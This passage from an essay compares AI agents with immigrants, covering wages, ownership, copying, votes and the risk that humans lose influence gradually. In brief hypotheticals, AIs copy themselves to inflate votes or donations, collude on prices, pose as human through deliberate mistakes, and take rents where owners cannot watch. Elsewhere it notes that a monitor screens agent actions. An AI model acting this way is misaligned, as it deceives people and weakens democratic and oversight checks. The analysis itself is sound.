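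Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes this idea precise by assuming that AI can do any human work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He divides work into "bottlenecks" and "supplementary" work. As an economy grows, it needs more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, while supplementary work, such as perhaps the arts, can stay the same size. Under these assumptions, he proves that AIs eventually take on every bottleneck. People may go on working alongside them, but their wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work.

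Restrepo explains why humans and AIs would not each specialise, as comparative advantage might suggest. If only humans did some essential job, its output would stay fixed while the output of everything AIs did expanded. It would then become worthwhile to put some computing power into that job too. He compares this to a small country trading with a huge one. The huge country can produce both goods, so its costs set the price of each.

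His conclusion about wages is still fairly hopeful. In the model, people as a group never earn less than they did before AI. If 1% of the workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to. The move would increase total output if they produced more there than they earn outside, but a competitive economy already allocates its workers to produce as much as possible. So they must earn at least as much outside as they would produce in the zone.

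The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the model's only inputs are computing power and human skill. It leaves out the offices, tractors and land that make today's workers productive and mostly belong to somebody else. Restrepo admits that a zone without AI would have to compete for such things. He replies that wages and the income from land together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of some people, but the renters whose town has sold its farmland to a data centre own only their labour.

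Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their published reply, *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain, because Restrepo compares a world without AI to one with full automation, while workers today would start from partial automation. They add that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. In Restrepo's own account of the transition, wages change smoothly if computing power is the limiting factor, but if the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a group of workers can suddenly lose its wage premium when its last task is automated. A tax accountant might earn more each year while software handles the routine returns, then lose most of her income once it can handle the difficult ones.

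Labour's share of income does much worse than wages in this model and goes to zero. Restrepo compares the computing power of brains and machines, citing estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the lower figure, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^25 operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22, so brains had roughly eight thousand times as much. AI capacity would match the brains' total after thirteen doublings. Once machines had a hundred times as much as all our brains, wages would be at most about 1% of total income, and the owners of computing power would receive almost everything else.

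According to the same paper, labour could keep part of the income for a long time if physical bottleneck tasks need so much computing power that people go on doing them. Walking over rough ground or folding laundry is easy for us but takes a great deal of computing, as Moravec noticed in the 1980s. People would do such tasks forever only if computing power stopped growing or no amount of it were enough, and Restrepo assumes neither.

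### When people want people

Some customers want a human to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay to watch people struggle and succeed. Restrepo doubts that much work is like this. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if an AI were as skilled as the best in the world, knew you perfectly and never got tired. He expects some hospitality and live performance to remain human, but even there wages can't rise above the cost of automating the work.

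Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, allow for "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, that a society decides to keep for humans. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and let wages grow even when machines could do everything. But they note that the jobs might not stay human. If AI judges proved much fairer, it would be hard to defend leaving cases to biased humans, and a robot priest might pass as human by making a few deliberate mistakes.

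Nostalgic jobs, which survive because customers prefer human workers, are an awkward remedy for lost wages if one accepts the charge of nativism. A client who keeps her accountant only because he is human seems suspect on grounds of fairness to AIs, but accountants would keep their wages if many clients did the same.

In Korinek and Suh's main model, wages depend on a race between automation and new capital. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the tasks that remain, while new capital raises them by making those workers scarcer. They rank tasks by how much computing each needs and simulate four scenarios.

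| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail stays human | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

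After the collapse, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital, which on their numbers leaves the wage about 64% below where it began. Output grows by 18% a year, doubling roughly every four years. Labour's share of income keeps shrinking because capital grows while the number of workers does not. With five units of capital per worker, labour gets a sixth of income, and with fifty it gets about 2%.

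The model's results change with its assumptions. If AI speeds up research, better technology eventually raises wages even in the scenario where they collapse. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. If a government holds back automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, wages keep rising, but the country eventually gives up nearly all of the output it could have had.

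Other economists stress that wages can rise as labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise wages there. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share, though most machines in those decades still needed people to run them.

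*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models when more AI would lower wages. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and people, which measures how readily employers swap one for the other. In the model, more AI lowers labour's share of income if this elasticity is above 1, but lowers the wage only if it is above one divided by physical capital's share. If that share is a third, the wage threshold is 3, so with an elasticity of 2, people would get a smaller share of income but higher wages. If AI is a perfect copy of a worker, the elasticity is infinite and the wage falls. Similarly, the evidence on immigrants is reassuring because they turned out to be imperfect substitutes for natives.

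### Who gets the money

In his Quillette essay on reasonable fears, Hanson sorts the future into three groups:

- the AIs themselves
- those who own AIs or what AIs need, such as hardware, energy, patents and land
- everyone else, which today is almost everybody

If all three save at similar rates and suffer similar rates of theft, he expects the wealth of the first two to grow relative to the third as AIs become more capable. In a sudden transition, most people could lose their ability to earn a living wage, and without enough charity they might starve. He thinks a sudden transition is likely enough to plan for, though not the most likely outcome.

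The AIs would not do especially well either. Whenever a copy earned much more than its running costs, somebody would make another, so Hanson expects AI wages to stay near subsistence, which for an AI is the cost of its chips and electricity. Suppose a copy earns $2.10 an hour and costs $2.00 to run. An owner who frees it and rents it the chips gives up ten cents an hour, and might lose nothing if free AIs work harder. Hanson therefore thinks that humans can prosper by owning other assets, and that enslaving AIs would gain their owners little and risk a revolt.

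The ten-cent figure holds only if anyone can make copies. If only one company holds a model, it can limit the number of copies and charge far more than they cost to run. That company might lose a fortune if its AI were free to take its skills elsewhere, so it would probably lobby against AI freedom. Hanson also says that AIs close to important decisions could collect "agency rents", as human managers do when distant shareholders can't see what they are doing. An AI that did so would earn more than subsistence and could save.

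Bryan Caplan argued with Hanson about the same future. In a passage quoted in ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*, Caplan reports that Hanson conceded wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, but said humans would consume much more because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Caplan summarized this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economists Julian Simon, who thought growing populations make people richer, and Thomas Malthus, who thought they keep wages down.

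ThinkProgress objects that the slogan should be Simon for capital and Malthus for labour, which is roughly what Karl Marx predicted. It argues that we could peacefully share the surplus under socialism if the robots are only machines, but should expect a slave revolt if they are sentient. The correction is fair, because "humans" would own the robots only in the sense that Americans own Manhattan. On Hanson's account, nearly everyone starts in the third group, and someone who owns only her labour doesn't become rich because the average human does.

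He proposes that people become owners in advance, through what he calls robots-took-most-jobs insurance. The policy would pay out only if AI had suddenly taken most jobs, and the money would come from a portfolio of the assets that AIs need. An ordinary insurer would probably go bankrupt in that situation, but this portfolio would be worth most when the claims came in. Because it would hold assets in many countries, it wouldn't matter much where the AI economy developed.

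Because the policy pays in only one scenario, it costs less than buying the assets outright. If that scenario has a 5% chance, a policy that pays $400,000 should cost about $20,000, leaving aside interest and fees. That is still more than many people have. Hanson says benefactors could buy policies for others. A government could do the same, but covering 200 million adults at that price would cost $4 trillion, which it would have to raise in taxes. The policy also doesn't cover gradual losses. Our eight accountants would get nothing, because the AI firm has taken hardly any jobs besides theirs.

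### The same complaint about cheap labour

The accountants can complain that they lost their income while the firm's owner and customers gained, and that complaint is not about AIs being outsiders. It also gives them no reason to want AIs enslaved, because a copy that owns itself and works for $2 an hour undercuts them just as much as one that somebody owns. A resident who says he cares only about wages but insists that AIs must never own themselves probably has some other objection to AIs.

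Restrictionists make the same complaint about migrants. *Factsheet Analysis of National Academies of Sciences findings* (2024), from NumbersUSA, a group that campaigns for less immigration, quotes an outside reviewer of the National Academies' report who says that immigration benefits owners of capital by lowering some Americans' wages. It also quotes Borjas, who calls immigration "just another income redistribution program". The Heritage Foundation's *Does Current Immigration Economically Benefit Ordinary US Citizens?* (2016) also says that immigration may shift substantial income from workers to owners.

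J.D. Vance, now the American vice president, has a different complaint about migrants, that they slow the development of new machines. In a speech quoted in Bet On It's *Immigration, Innovation, and Half-Truths*, he calls cheap labour "a crutch that inhibits innovation". Caplan replies in the same post that inventors' time is limited, and that making migrants scarce would lead inventors to work on a problem cheap labour had already solved. Presumably Vance expects new machines to make American workers more productive, as machines usually have. If the machines were copies of the workers, they could lower the workers' pay, and someone who shared Vance's aims would have to choose between innovation and higher pay.

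So the accountants can't show that they aren't being nativist merely by pointing to lost income, since nativists do that too. The test is whether the claim is true and whether the person making it would be satisfied if compensated for the loss.

There is much more evidence about how immigration affects wages than about how AI will. Decades of research suggest that immigrants have cost native workers little on average, and that any losses are concentrated and may be temporary. Someone who knows this and still says that immigrants impoverish the country needs to explain why. There is no comparable record for AI, and respectable models predict anything from steadily rising wages to a collapse in wages. A worker who fears a collapse may turn out to be wrong, but she isn't ignoring evidence.

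Compensation is a policy, but offering it can also test motives. In the earlier example, the AI firm saved each client $800 on a tax return. An accountant who moved to other work lost $400, so the clients could have repaid her and kept half of the saving. If she accepts the money and drops her objection, it was about income. A restrictionist could be offered the same bargain, with the gains from immigration used to make up any wages natives lost. One of Caplan's readers thanked him for clarifying the point about innovation but said he opposed open borders for non-economic reasons. Compensation would not satisfy that reader, who was honest that his objection was not about wages.

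The bargain is much harder to strike with AI. An accountant who can find no other work loses $1,000 a return, which is more than her clients save, so somebody else has to pay the rest of her compensation. An immigrant usually gains a great deal by moving, so a country could charge her a fee and give the money to the workers she competes with. An AI earning near subsistence could not pay such a fee. The money would have to come from the owners of chips, energy and land, and since other work might never return, they would have to keep paying. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. If output grew as fast as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, workers would gain far more from sharing it than from a ban on automation.

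Someone could refuse even a generous offer of compensation for losing her work to AIs without being prejudiced. She may enjoy her work or want to be useful. Restrepo's title, "We Won't Be Missed," refers to the idea that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas nobody would miss us in a world of advanced AI. Her refusal is specific to AIs only if she would accept the same offer after losing her work to a human.

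The accountant may also doubt that the payments will last. Low-paid natives have reason to doubt promises to share the gains from immigration, but most of them would still have jobs if the government broke its promise. If nobody needs the accountant's work, she can't go on strike, and her income would depend on the machines' owners continuing to pay a tax that they had good reason to lobby against.

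## Numbers, votes and political influence

Even if the AI accounting firm shared the town's tastes and repaid the eight accountants for their losses, some residents would still ask how many more AIs are coming. Opponents of immigration ask the same about foreigners, but Grace thinks AI makes the question much more serious. Until now, she writes, people could only make a new "guy" by having a baby. The number of guys in the world therefore could not jump, though the number in one country could through immigration, and she notes that large influxes have historically caused great concern. Starting a new AI guy will be trivial, and because AI guys are useful for all kinds of work, she expects their numbers to explode as never before.

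### Two growing populations

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose a country with 200 million voters admits a million migrants a year. Leaving aside births and deaths, the migrants would need 200 years to match the original voters in number. Now suppose a population of 30,000 AI agents doubles every year. That is about as many as were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The agents would match the original voters in number in about 13 years.

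| Years from now | Migrants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 million | 1 million |
| 8 | 8 million | 7.7 million |
| 9 | 9 million | 15 million |
| 12 | 12 million | 123 million |
| 13 | 13 million | 246 million |

The migrants outnumber the agents for eight years, but the agents match the whole electorate before the end of the thirteenth.

The yearly doubling is an assumption, since Anthropic's figure describes a single month. If the number of agents grew by 20% a year, it would take about 48 years to reach 200 million, and a shortage of chips or electricity could stop the growth long before that. But the 30,000 agents are on one platform at one company, so the world's total is already larger.

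Real migration has changed populations much less than either column shows. Immigrants made up 14.8% of the American population in 1890, 4.7% in 1970 and a little over 15% in 2025. Tens of millions of people arrived between those dates, but immigrants die, and their American-born children count as natives. Some countries, such as Israel and Kuwait, have changed faster. But no country can receive more migrants than other countries have raised, a limit that doesn't apply to AIs.

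### Counting agents and counting persons

The 30,000 agents cannot be counted like 30,000 people who have moved to a town, because a developer can split the same job among ten agents or give it all to one. There is also no evidence that these agents want to vote. Soni reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured, and that a monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out.

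The agents' activity may be a better measure than their number. They made more than a billion decisions in August, or roughly a thousand a day for each agent running. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and pass about 50 of the most urgent to humans. The number of agents could double without any more people being able to read what they did.

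In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI could count as a person in the sense that matters for politics, even if it felt nothing. They start from John Rawls's later work, in which a citizen is anyone who has a sense of justice and can form and pursue an idea of a good life. They don't think today's AIs have these capacities. A person exercises them over a whole life, while a copy of a model may run for only a few minutes. But they think developers could soon build AIs that have them.

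Such an AI might split into any number of copies, merge them again, return to an earlier version of itself, and last indefinitely. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there would be a clear answer to how many persons it was. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) also leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person in a second place. By contrast, there is a definite number of immigrants, even though nativists often exaggerate it.

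### Rules that rely on separate people

Voting is the most obvious case, because AIs could gain votes by copying themselves. Suppose AIs could vote and a copy cost $2 an hour to run, as in the earlier example about wages. An AI with $2 million could run a million copies for the hour it takes to vote and switch them off before the count. A human who wants a million more votes for his party has to persuade a million people or raise children who can't vote until they are eighteen.

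Copies of an AI can cause trouble even where only humans have the vote. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) says that online democracy must admit only real people, give each a single vote, and keep out "Sybil attacks", in which one participant poses as many. Town meetings are vulnerable too. If a council gives everyone who asks three minutes to speak, hearing 30,000 AI agents would take 1,500 hours.

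Limits on political donations have the same weakness. In the 2025–26 election cycle, American law let an individual give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election. If 30,000 copies of an AI counted as individuals, together they could give one candidate $105 million per election. The law already forbids giving money in somebody else's name, which would cover an owner who handed each copy $3,500 to donate. Donations from copies that had earned their own money would be harder to deal with. But an AI-run company doesn't need to donate through copies, because American companies may already spend unlimited amounts on political advertising that they don't coordinate with a candidate.

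Antitrust law forbids rival firms to agree on prices, but American courts hold that a company cannot conspire with a subsidiary it wholly owns. Suppose three competing accounting firms all run copies of the same model, and the copies settle on the same high price because they reason the same way. The clients overpay whether the law treats the copies as separate parties, which leaves no agreement for a prosecutor to prove, or as one party, which cannot conspire with itself.

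A jury protects defendants partly because its members can make different mistakes. If each of twelve jurors had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking an innocent person guilty, and their mistakes were independent, all twelve would be wrong about once in a trillion trials, compared with once in ten for twelve copies of an AI that always agreed. Real jurors hear the same evidence and influence one another, so their mistakes are far from independent, but much closer to it than the copies' would be.

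### A vote for each copy?

Beyond fraud, Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if digital minds really had moral status and we treated them by the democratic principles we already accept. Digital minds might soon be an enormous majority, which would entitle them to political control, including over welfare payments and property rights, even if no single AI mattered more than a human. A critic complains, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one mind that outweighs a person and many minds that do so together. The complaint is fair, but the number of voters alone would decide an election.

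Such a majority could sharply reduce welfare payments to humans. A government with $4 trillion to share among 200 million adults can pay each of them $20,000 a year. If two billion digital minds had an equal claim, each human and AI would get about $1,800. An AI might live well on that, but a human without other income would starve. The government could avoid this by favouring humans or by limiting how fast AIs multiply, but Shulman and Bostrom think we should be uneasy about both. They ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and point out that limiting human births would violate reproductive freedom.

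Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any such rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans in the same position. Suppose people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by requiring permits or making parents post a bond large enough to support the child. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to stop the rich from winning elections with "voting-clones", for example by making anyone who creates a duplicate share her vote with it. If we would accept these rules for ourselves, we can apply them to AIs without prejudice.

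Making copies of an AI share one vote works well against clones made for polling day. If an AI made nine copies of itself, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote, so it would gain nothing. But after twenty years in different jobs, the ten might be as different as siblings, and they would still share one vote, while ten human siblings would have ten. A developer could also make small changes to a model and claim that it was a new original. Officials would have to decide how different two AIs must be to count as two, a question that doesn't arise with human immigrants.

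Migrants become citizens one at a time. In the United States, a permanent resident usually waits five years, takes a test in English and civics, and swears an oath. A waiting period would stop people from copying an AI just before an election to gain votes, but if the AI population doubled every year, the number of AI voters would still double every year, starting five years later. The civics test is meant to show what each applicant has learned, but if one copy of an AI passes, they all will. It also isn't clear that one copy's oath would bind the others.

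A closer equivalent to naturalisation would admit a whole family of copies at once and give it a fixed share of votes, however large it grew. Democracies sometimes give equal representation to unequal populations already. Wyoming, for example, has as many senators as California. But the arrangement would create a strong incentive to make new families of AIs, so a country that adopted it would have to limit those as well.

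### Rights to trade without rights to vote

A simpler arrangement would let AIs own property and make contracts but not vote, as Salib and Goldstein suggest. Whether this would be fair depends on the AI. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. She has no say in the laws and social rules she lives under. She can't vote, own property or make contracts of her own accord, and her developer won't let her form political opinions in case they annoy customers. If Emma could own property and make contracts, she would still have no say over the government that taxed her. Walzer's objection to keeping guest workers permanently outside citizenship would apply to her, though not to a program that has no interests.

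Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not want everything to depend on whether an AI can feel. They think it would be insulting for a state to examine somebody's inner life before deciding whether she counts. They also reject giving artificial persons the same set of rights as humans. Rawls assumed that citizens are vulnerable and roughly equal in power, so nobody can dominate the rest and everyone has a reason to cooperate. A being that can be in many places at once, and needs electricity instead of food, may have no such reason. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that we would have to rethink what such different persons owe one another. They ask how many votes an AI that copies itself should have, but do not answer.

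Kuwait has long kept most of its residents out of politics, but it can deport them, and its citizens own the oil. If AIs came to own most of a country's wealth, denying them the vote would do less to keep them out of politics. Harari's question of whether to recognise AIs as legal persons is therefore partly about political influence, because a legal person can hire lobbyists.

### When the state no longer needs people

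Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control of their societies even if no AI ever plotted against them. They think governments and economies serve people fairly well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because governments and firms depend on people. They suspect this dependence matters more than we notice, because we have never seen what happens without it.

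Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that the need for taxes, workers and soldiers pushed states to become more responsive to their people. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators depend on police and troops who might refuse an order. If AI firms paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and so needs its people's consent less.

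Companies would have similar incentives. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the American economy, and wages fund most of what they spend. If AIs took over the work, people would lose influence both as workers and as customers. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend the profits lobbying for laws that let them replace more. Families and firms would have less reason to pay for training in skills that machines were about to acquire, which would speed up the change. In the mild case, people would live comfortably but have less and less say. In the worst case, AIs would outbid them for land and energy, and they could not meet their basic needs.

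Kulveit and colleagues compare the mild version to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Some of their cultures are in certain ways more expressive than ever, with modern tools and larger audiences, but they have little influence in the countries that surround them. The newcomers in that case were human immigrants and their descendants, who used a great deal of force, whereas lawful AI competitors would reach a similar position without force.

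This account of incentives is plausible, but governments also serve people for reasons other than need. They spend heavily on pensioners, who have stopped working and will never fight, partly because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers and soldiers support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old, and that machines have no such reason. Norway is harder for them to explain. It was already a stable democracy when it struck a large oil field in 1969, and it has since put much of the revenue into a fund for its citizens. If the rentier comparison is sound, voters who secure a share of AI income before they lose their bargaining power may be able to keep it.

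*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped while employers and armies still needed most people, the rest of the argument would not follow.

Immigrants usually make a state more dependent on people. They pay taxes, can go on strike, and may refuse to fire on a crowd if they serve in the army. Rulers have sometimes hired foreigners because they were less likely to refuse such orders. When Parisians stormed the Tuileries palace in 1792, the king's Swiss Guards fought, while many French National Guards joined the crowd. But the Swiss needed pay and could be frightened, and there were fewer than a thousand of them. An army of AIs might have none of these limits.

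### Must AIs act together?

Comparing the number of AIs with the number of humans assumes that all the AIs would take the same side. Hanson denies this, and his defenders say that AIs would have no more reason to unite than smart people do. Future conflicts might divide both humans and AIs. Nativists also commonly make the mistake of treating foreigners as a single bloc. Many American Protestants once feared that Catholics would vote as the Pope told them to, and in 1960 John F. Kennedy had to assure voters that he would not take orders from the Vatican.

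The number of AI voters is a poor measure of their political influence, because that also depends on whether they decide independently. Suppose a hundred million AIs could vote, and each decided independently and was equally likely to support either of two candidates. They would typically shift the margin by only about 10,000 votes. If they were copies that all voted the same way, they would shift it by a hundred million.

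The number of AIs matters less than how alike they are. Copies of a model have had the same training and may respond in the same way to the same news, whereas people are shaped by different parents, teachers and rivals. AIs from five developers could therefore vote almost as five large blocs. Developers might make their models more varied, or copies might grow apart as they worked for different owners, but nobody can assume that either will happen.

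The reply is weaker against the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which does not require AIs to cooperate. If a thousand companies each replace their workers for their own reasons, the government will still depend less on workers.

### Did humanity ever steer?

A different reply is that humans have never controlled their future. Ben Garfinkel points out on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody decided farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that larger states, widespread slavery and more disease would follow. Nobody really chose the modern world either. He thinks no generation can choose what comes next as long as there is strong competition or much random drift.

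He still sees reason to worry, but he suggests replacing "losing control" with more precise fears: that people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, that they might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in, or that humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control for the first time. He thinks AI could turn out much worse by our standards than farming did by the standards of hunter-gatherers.

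Garfinkel is right that humanity as a whole never controlled the course of history. But kings and landlords always needed peasants, and Kulveit and colleagues say that societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. History could go badly for centuries without making people unnecessary. If AIs did make them unnecessary, there would be more reason than before to worry that no one is in charge.

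### Old alarms about being outnumbered

In 1751 Benjamin Franklin worried that German immigrants would soon be numerous enough to make Pennsylvania German. In the same essay he predicted that the English colonists, if they doubled every twenty-five years, would outnumber the people of England within a century. He was right about the doubling, and by 1850 the United States had about 23 million people, more than England. Many more Germans came, but their descendants learned English and married their neighbours, so Pennsylvania did not become German.

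Franklin wrongly assumed that the two groups would stay separate, and anyone who uses the table of migrants and agents to raise an alarm may be making the same mistake. AIs might mix so thoroughly with human firms and families that "us" and "them" stop being useful labels. But the Germans assimilated partly by having children with English speakers, and children born in Pennsylvania would not feel like newcomers. AIs can't assimilate that way. Learning the local language is usually a sign that a foreigner is settling in, but some AIs already speak it perfectly, so their fluency wouldn't show whether they had assimilated.

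### A limit that isn't hostile

For most purposes, AI differs from immigration in scale only by degree. A town whose population doubles in a year will run short of housing, and its residents will lose patience, whoever the newcomers are. Grace thinks a horde of newcomers would probably not threaten extinction on its own. But she points out that until now everyone has been born with one brain's worth of thinking, and has usually used some of it to work out their own political interests. Each migrant therefore adds only one brain's worth, however many arrive.

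Under rules that count heads, AIs differ from immigrants in kind, because money can buy more AIs to be counted. This difference comes from AIs' ability to be copied, not from their being artificial. A country might naturalise AIs much as it does migrants if they could multiply no faster than humans do, and one person, one vote would fail even without AIs if humans could duplicate themselves overnight.

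Whoever starts an independent agent might have to post a bond to cover its upkeep and any damage it does. A regulator could let the number of agents grow only as fast as auditors learn to check them. A single donation limit could cover all agents that have the same owner or were copied from the same original, so that copying an agent would not add influence. None of these limits requires anyone to dislike AIs or to switch off those already running. Carens's conditions for limiting immigration would also be reasonable here.

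A numerical limit can reflect prejudice. In 1924 Congress capped immigration from each European country at 2% of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1890. It chose 1890 because most Italians, Poles and Russian Jews had arrived later, so the formula admitted few of them. A cap on AIs would deserve the same suspicion if lawmakers designed it to keep out one foreign developer's models while letting a domestic company run unlimited copies.

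A town council could let an accounting firm send one speaker to its meetings, whether the firm runs five AI agents or five thousand. It would apply the same rule to a bank with five thousand human employees. A resident who wanted to deny the firm even that one speaker would need a reason other than the number of agents.
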